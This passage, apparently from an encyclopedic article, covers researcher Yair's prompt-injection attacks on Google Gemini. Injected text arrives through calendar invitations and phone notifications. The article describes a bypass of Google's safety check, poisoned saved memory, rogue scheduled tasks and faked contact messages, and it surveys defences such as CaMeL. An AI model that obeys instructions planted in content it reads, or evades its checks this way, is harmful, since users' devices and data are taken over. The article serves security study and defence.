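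The researchers had argued in the paper that most people never change the default for these settings, which helps their case only if the default is permissive. They also noted Google's warning that the known-sender option may reveal to people that they are not in the user's contacts, which could discourage some users from choosing it. Their best argument was that an attacker who knows the victim can get past the stricter setting too, but this does not apply to a spammer writing to strangers.

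### Press and expert reactions

Most news reports focused on the smart home. Wired and BGR's *Hackers Used An Infected Calendar Invite To Hack Gemini* both reported that the researchers believed theirs was the first physical attack through generative AI. Without the words "generative AI", the claim would be false, since the attack on the Jeep had physical consequences ten years earlier.

Some news outlets reported the 73% figure less carefully. Android Authority's *Poisoned calendar invite shows just how easily Gemini can be tricked* (2025) reported that nearly three-quarters of the scenarios posed a high to critical risk, but did not explain how the researchers had rated the risk. The Decoder cited the figure as evidence that users badly needed better protection. It also wrote that the attacks required no technical expertise, although the researchers assumed in their scoring that the attacker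 had a computing graduate's skills.

Wen told Wired that Google took the findings "extremely seriously" and that they had sped up its work on defences. But he said real attacks of this kind were "exceedingly rare", according to Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home*. Daily Security Review's *Google Calendar Invites Let Researchers Hijack Gemini in Stealthy Prompt-Injection Attack* quotes a statement in which he credited "Ben Nassi and team" with helping Google to fix the problem "before it could be exploited".

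Wen gave no numbers, but the researchers did not dispute that such attacks were rare. Their paper lists the small number of real cases among the reasons the industry underestimated the danger. An attack can be easy to carry out and still uncommon, perhaps because criminals have simpler ways to make money or because few people yet let an assistant control anything valuable. Both could change quickly. Victims may also not notice an attack, since an event missing from a calendar looks much like a mistake.

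The three researchers usually spoke jointly in 2025, so it is often hard to separate Yair's opinions from those of his co-authors. According to Expert Insights, Nassi explained promptware at Black Hat and described it as a critical threat to LLM applications. Yair gave his own assessment of the fixes in his 2026 article for SafeBreach, where he wrote that Google had "invested significant effort" in them.

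The computer security writer Bruce Schneier recommended the paper on 3 September in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (Schneier on Security, 2025). He called it "really good research" but was more pessimistic than Google about a solution. He wrote that prompt injection is "a fundamental property of current LLM technology" because the systems cannot separate trusted commands from untrusted data, and concluded that nobody could block such attacks as a class without new fundamental science. In the comments, one reader wondered whether everyone would agree to weight the paper's four kinds of harm equally, and another doubted that even new science would help.

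Wen expected prompt injection to "be with us for a while", but hoped that ordinary users would eventually not have to worry about it much. This is compatible with Schneier's view of the models, because a company can limit the damage without solving the underlying problem. For example, a confirmation request can keep a window closed even if the LLM has accepted the attacker's instruction. Google later wrote that indirect prompt injection is not a problem you "solve" and move on from.

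## The notification attack and Yair's views on AI assistants (August 2025 to December 2026)

On 17 August 2025, a week after the DEF CON talk, Yair told Google about a second set of attacks on Gemini. He published them on 3 June 2026 in an article for SafeBreach. This time the injected text arrived in an ordinary message to the victim's phone, and Gemini's voice assistant processed it while reading notifications aloud.

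### Notifications as a way in

On Android phones, Gemini's Utilities agent can read notifications. Asking Gemini for new messages therefore brings other people's text into the conversation, as asking about the week's events had brought in invitation titles. Yair listed WhatsApp, Slack, Signal, Instagram, Messenger and SMS as possible sources, and called the attack surface "effectively infinite". That is an exaggeration, since the attacker still needs some way to message the victim. The Hacker News also pointed out that Gemini cannot read notifications on iPhones or on the web. But the attack did not depend on calendar settings, which Google had raised as an objection in 2025.

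Yair chose the voice assistant because it is built for conversation. When it asks a question, it turns on the microphone and waits for a reply, which suits an attack that needs more than one message from the user. He also expected people to check notifications by voice mainly when they were not holding the phone, for example while driving.

By then Google had blocked delayed tool invocation. Yair got past the block with a technique he named Fake Context Alignment, which made the user and Gemini's safety check interpret the same exchange differently.

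Yair reported that he could reproduce most of the 2025 effects. He could control windows, boilers and lights, open web pages that revealed the user's approximate location or started a download, and make the phone join a Zoom call and stream video. He could also make Gemini produce spam, phishing messages and abuse.

His list does not include the leaks of meeting titles and email subjects. In 2025 Gemini had sent that text out of the account in a web address. Yair found that it now seemed to refuse addresses with extra data attached, so this part of Google's link screening may have worked. Kaspersky's *Attacks on Gemini* suggests that an attacker could still leak information through links, but Yair reports no test of this in his article.

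Three of the effects were new:

- **Saved memory.** Yair made Gemini store a false name for the user, "Danny". The three researchers had failed to change long-term memory in 2025. The false name did no harm, but saved memory belongs to the user's account, so a more damaging entry could affect Gemini on the user's other devices too.
- **Recurring tasks.** He made Gemini schedule a daily reading of the user's recent messages at 8 p.m. Such a task would keep bringing in outside text without a new request from the user.
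- **Faked messages from contacts.** Gemini could announce a message from the victim's manager that the manager had never sent. Yair could also attribute a false message to a real contact without knowing any of the victim's contacts beforehand, so an attacker could try this on many people at once.

As in 2025, the evidence consists of demonstrations, with no success rates. For the Zoom video, Yair configured the test phone by hand to imitate a website that a real attacker would have to set up. The demonstrations show that Gemini could carry out these actions, but not how many users would have replied as the attack required.

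Google confirmed on 14 November 2025, 89 days after the report, that improvements to its content classifier had stopped the attacks. It made the change on its own servers, so users didn't have to install anything. Jungco (2026) reported in *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* that the researchers had found no evidence of real-world use. Users can close off this route entirely by disconnecting the Utilities agent or withdrawing Gemini's permission to read notifications.

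### What the bypass required

Nassi and colleagues had estimated that an attacker would need doctoral-level skills, a cluster of specialised processors, inside knowledge and months of preparation to get past a good set of defences. Yair didn't see how Google had built its check. He worked by trial and error, inferring how the check probably behaved from which requests Gemini accepted and refused.

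The paper's own scale gives a rough measure of the difference. Yair's attack needed only ordinary equipment (3), could happen at any time (3), required the victim's contact details (2) and relied on a routine request (2). SafeBreach does not report how long the work took, and Yair has more experience than a computing graduate. Even with low scores for expertise (1) and preparation time (0), the average is:

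(3 + 1 + 3 + 2 + 0 + 2) / 6 = 1.83

That is just enough to make the attack likely, and a likely attack with a critical impact is a very high risk. The paper had predicted an average of 1.17 and a medium risk.

The comparison is imperfect because Google's fixes were not the five defences the paper had modelled. For example, Yair did not test his attack against A/B testing, which compares what the assistant would do with and without the outside material.

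But his result reveals a weakness in those defences. Three of the five (control flow integrity, A/B testing and the limits on chaining) rely at least partly on asking the user for approval, which protects users only if they know what they are approving. If the request is part of a conversation that outside text can influence, the attacker may be able to influence the request too. A separate message from the phone, in fixed wording that the LLM cannot change, would be harder to falsify but less convenient, especially for a driver who cannot look at the screen.

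### Yair's own views

Yair's 2026 article is the best source for his opinions, since he had previously written about Gemini mostly with Nassi and Cohen. He argues that companies must track every channel between the assistant and its user, including output that the user does not notice. Everything Gemini produces can become part of the context for its next decision, so a safety check that relies on the user having noticed all of it may detect consent that the user never gave. Of Yair's views, his experiments support this one most directly. It is also practical, because a company can list the forms of output its assistant produces and test which of them reach the user.

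Yair's broadest criticism is that the "current architecture is flawed". He describes the LLM as a single "magic box" that receives instructions from the system and the user at the same time. As long as it works this way, he argues, an attacker only has to look legitimate enough to get past the safeguards. Schneier made a similar point about commands and data in 2025. Yair adds that the safeguards may share the weakness, because a conversation can mislead a check that relies on it to decide what the user wants. The two successful bypasses are good evidence that Gemini had this problem, but weaker evidence about assistants in general. Yair does not propose a specific design to replace the current one.

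He also warns that attackers can exploit people's trust in their contacts as well as in the AI. A strange request from Gemini might make a user suspicious, but the same request may seem normal if Gemini attributes it to the user's manager. This attack needs only the tool that reads notifications, so limits on what the assistant can do would not prevent it. Yair did not try it on anyone who was unaware of the test, so it is unknown how many people would obey such a message.

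Yair concludes that vendors must "move beyond localized mitigations" and reconsider how assistants handle trust, context and permissions across different channels. This is consistent with his earlier work on Quick Share, where Google's first fix also left the underlying fault in place. He told Dark Reading, in a remark that Jungco quotes, that "all external input is a potential instruction" and that companies should therefore treat it as untrusted. This is a sound rule for designers, but an assistant still has to use outside text to be helpful, and it is difficult to decide which uses to allow.

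The joint paper contains other opinions that Yair signed but that may not have been his in particular. The three researchers wrote that they believed LLM applications were, as of early 2025, more susceptible to promptware than to attacks on memory safety, but they gave no figures comparing the two. Memory-safety attacks exploit errors in how a program handles a computer's memory, and have long been a standard way to break into software. The researchers also hoped to change the industry's attitude before companies put LLMs in self-driving cars and humanoid robots.

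In their joint paper, Yair and his co-authors were more optimistic about repairs than he was a year later, when he called existing approaches "insufficient". He may have changed his mind after getting past Google's fixes, although he does not say so.

Yair's public statements are about product security and how outsiders can misuse an assistant. He does not take a position on AI alignment (whether an AI system's own aims match what people want) or on how governments should regulate AI.

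### Google's case for continual repair

In April 2026 Google said it expects to keep updating its defences indefinitely. It looks for new attacks through its own human testers, software that generates and refines attacks automatically, rewards for outside researchers, and public reports. Its staff reproduce each attack and enter it in a central catalogue. Google then generates variations of the attack, uses some to retrain its defences and keeps others aside to test the retrained defences. It also trains Gemini itself to ignore instructions inside retrieved material.

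Some of Google's defences do not depend on a model recognising an attack. User confirmation, link screening and limits on combining tools follow fixed rules, which Google can change quickly through a central system while it retrains its models, which takes longer. These defences go beyond patching individual prompts, and the limits on combining tools are a step towards the structural change that Yair wants.

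Google reported that the training had made attacks less successful without making Gemini less efficient in normal use, but gave no success rates. The main figure in its post is a 75% increase in its production of artificial attack data. The extra data may help the defences, but the figure does not measure how well they work. Variations of known attacks may also fail to cover a new idea, such as Yair's.

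In January 2026, for example, the security company Miggo reported that a malicious invitation could make Gemini summarise a victim's private meetings and put the summaries in a new calendar event, where the attackers could read them. According to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*, the instruction was in the invitation's description. The summaries leaked through the calendar itself, so a defence that checks web addresses would have had none to check.

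According to Android Authority, Miggo's head of research, Liad Eliyahu, said the attack worked despite the changes Google had made after the SafeBreach research. Google added further protections. In August 2026, *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (Townsend, 2026) described another method of hiding malicious instructions from both assistants' safeguards.

Kaspersky, which sells security software, calls this an endless game of cat and mouse and advises users to limit what Gemini can read and control. Google would probably agree that the game is endless, since it does not claim that it can end it. It aims to find and fix attacks before criminals use them, and by that measure it succeeded with Yair's. But this depends on researchers finding the attacks first and reporting them. Yair objects that an assistant should not remain open to the next attack of the same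 kind, and the record since August 2025 supports him.

### Separating instructions from data

Some researchers have tried to build the kind of separation that Yair finds missing. His doubts about screening also appear in *The LLMbda Calculus*, a 2026 paper on the theory of such systems, which argues that checking each prompt for malicious content "invites a fresh evasion for every detector". The best-known alternative is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025.

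CaMeL divides the work between two LLMs, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper on a successor design. A privileged LLM receives the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A quarantined LLM reads the untrusted material and extracts information from it, but cannot call tools. Ordinary software runs the program, labels each piece of information with its source and who may read it, and checks these labels against a set of rules before every action.

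If Gemini had worked this way when the user in Tel Aviv asked about the week's events, the privileged LLM would have planned to fetch the events and report them. The attacker's title would have reached only the quarantined LLM, which could not have opened anything. The user's polite reply would also have been harmless, provided that the privileged LLM never saw the earlier answer containing the title.

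That condition would be awkward in a conversation. When a user says "yes", the assistant needs the question it just asked as context, and that question may have drawn on someone else's message. A strict separation would protect against Yair's second attack by withholding some of that context. It would not necessarily stop false messages, because the quarantined LLM could still misreport what it read. To prevent those, the assistant could take the sender's name directly from the messaging app instead of from an LLM.

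Test results for CaMeL vary widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt injection tests, while completing a comparable number of tasks. In *ActGuard* (2026), which compared several defences on another set of tests called AgentDyn, CaMeL let no attack through but completed no tasks. It also cost twice as much to run as an undefended agent and took four times as long per task. But the comparison used a single model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and came from researchers proposing a rival defence.

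Assistants built like Gemini, with an orchestrator and several agents, have a further problem. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave each agent in such a system its own CaMeL protection. They planted an instruction in a database of job applications, then asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague. The database agent and the orchestrator both followed their plans, but the orchestrator included the summary in its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the applicants' details to an outsider as well as to the colleague.

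This resembles the window attack, in which the Google Home agent carried out the orchestrator's command because it could not detect that the command had started with an invitation. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed more generally that, under mild assumptions, protecting each agent separately cannot guarantee the security of a system with more than one agent if any of its tools returns untrusted data.

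Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent its instructions and any untrusted data through separate channels. They tested it with five LLMs on a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate protection for each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The last improvement is small, but attackers who knew about the gap between agents could target it. Agents completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, although the drop was modest for the strongest models.

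These results strengthen Yair's criticism of the magic box by showing that a different design is possible. They also help explain why a company might hesitate to adopt one. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that systems of this kind often relax their guarantees to stay usable, and each exception needs careful review. A general assistant such as Gemini, which has to handle almost any request, would probably need many exceptions. It looks more practical to use separation for the riskiest actions and layered screening for the rest.

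### Attacks outside the laboratory

How urgent this is depends partly on whether criminals are using prompt injection. In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for injected instructions on the public web, using Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion pages a month. Google first looked for typical phrases, then had Gemini judge whether the text was out of place, and then had people review the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, such as articles explaining prompt injection.

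The genuine examples included pranks, attempts to make assistants recommend a business, and instructions meant to keep AI agents away from a site. A small number were meant to steal data, and others were meant to delete the files on a user's computer. Google considered most of these crude and found no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. The number of malicious examples rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the starting number, so the increase could represent many pages or very few.

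Forcepoint, another security company, published its own evidence of such attacks in the same week. In *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Help Net Security concluded from the two reports that the web was "slowly but surely" filling with traps for AI agents. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because assistants can now do more and criminals can use AI to automate their work.

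Google's reassuring finding and its warning both apply mainly to public web pages. The archive leaves out most social media and any site that requires a login. It also contains no private calendars, mailboxes or phone notifications, where attacks like Yair's would appear.
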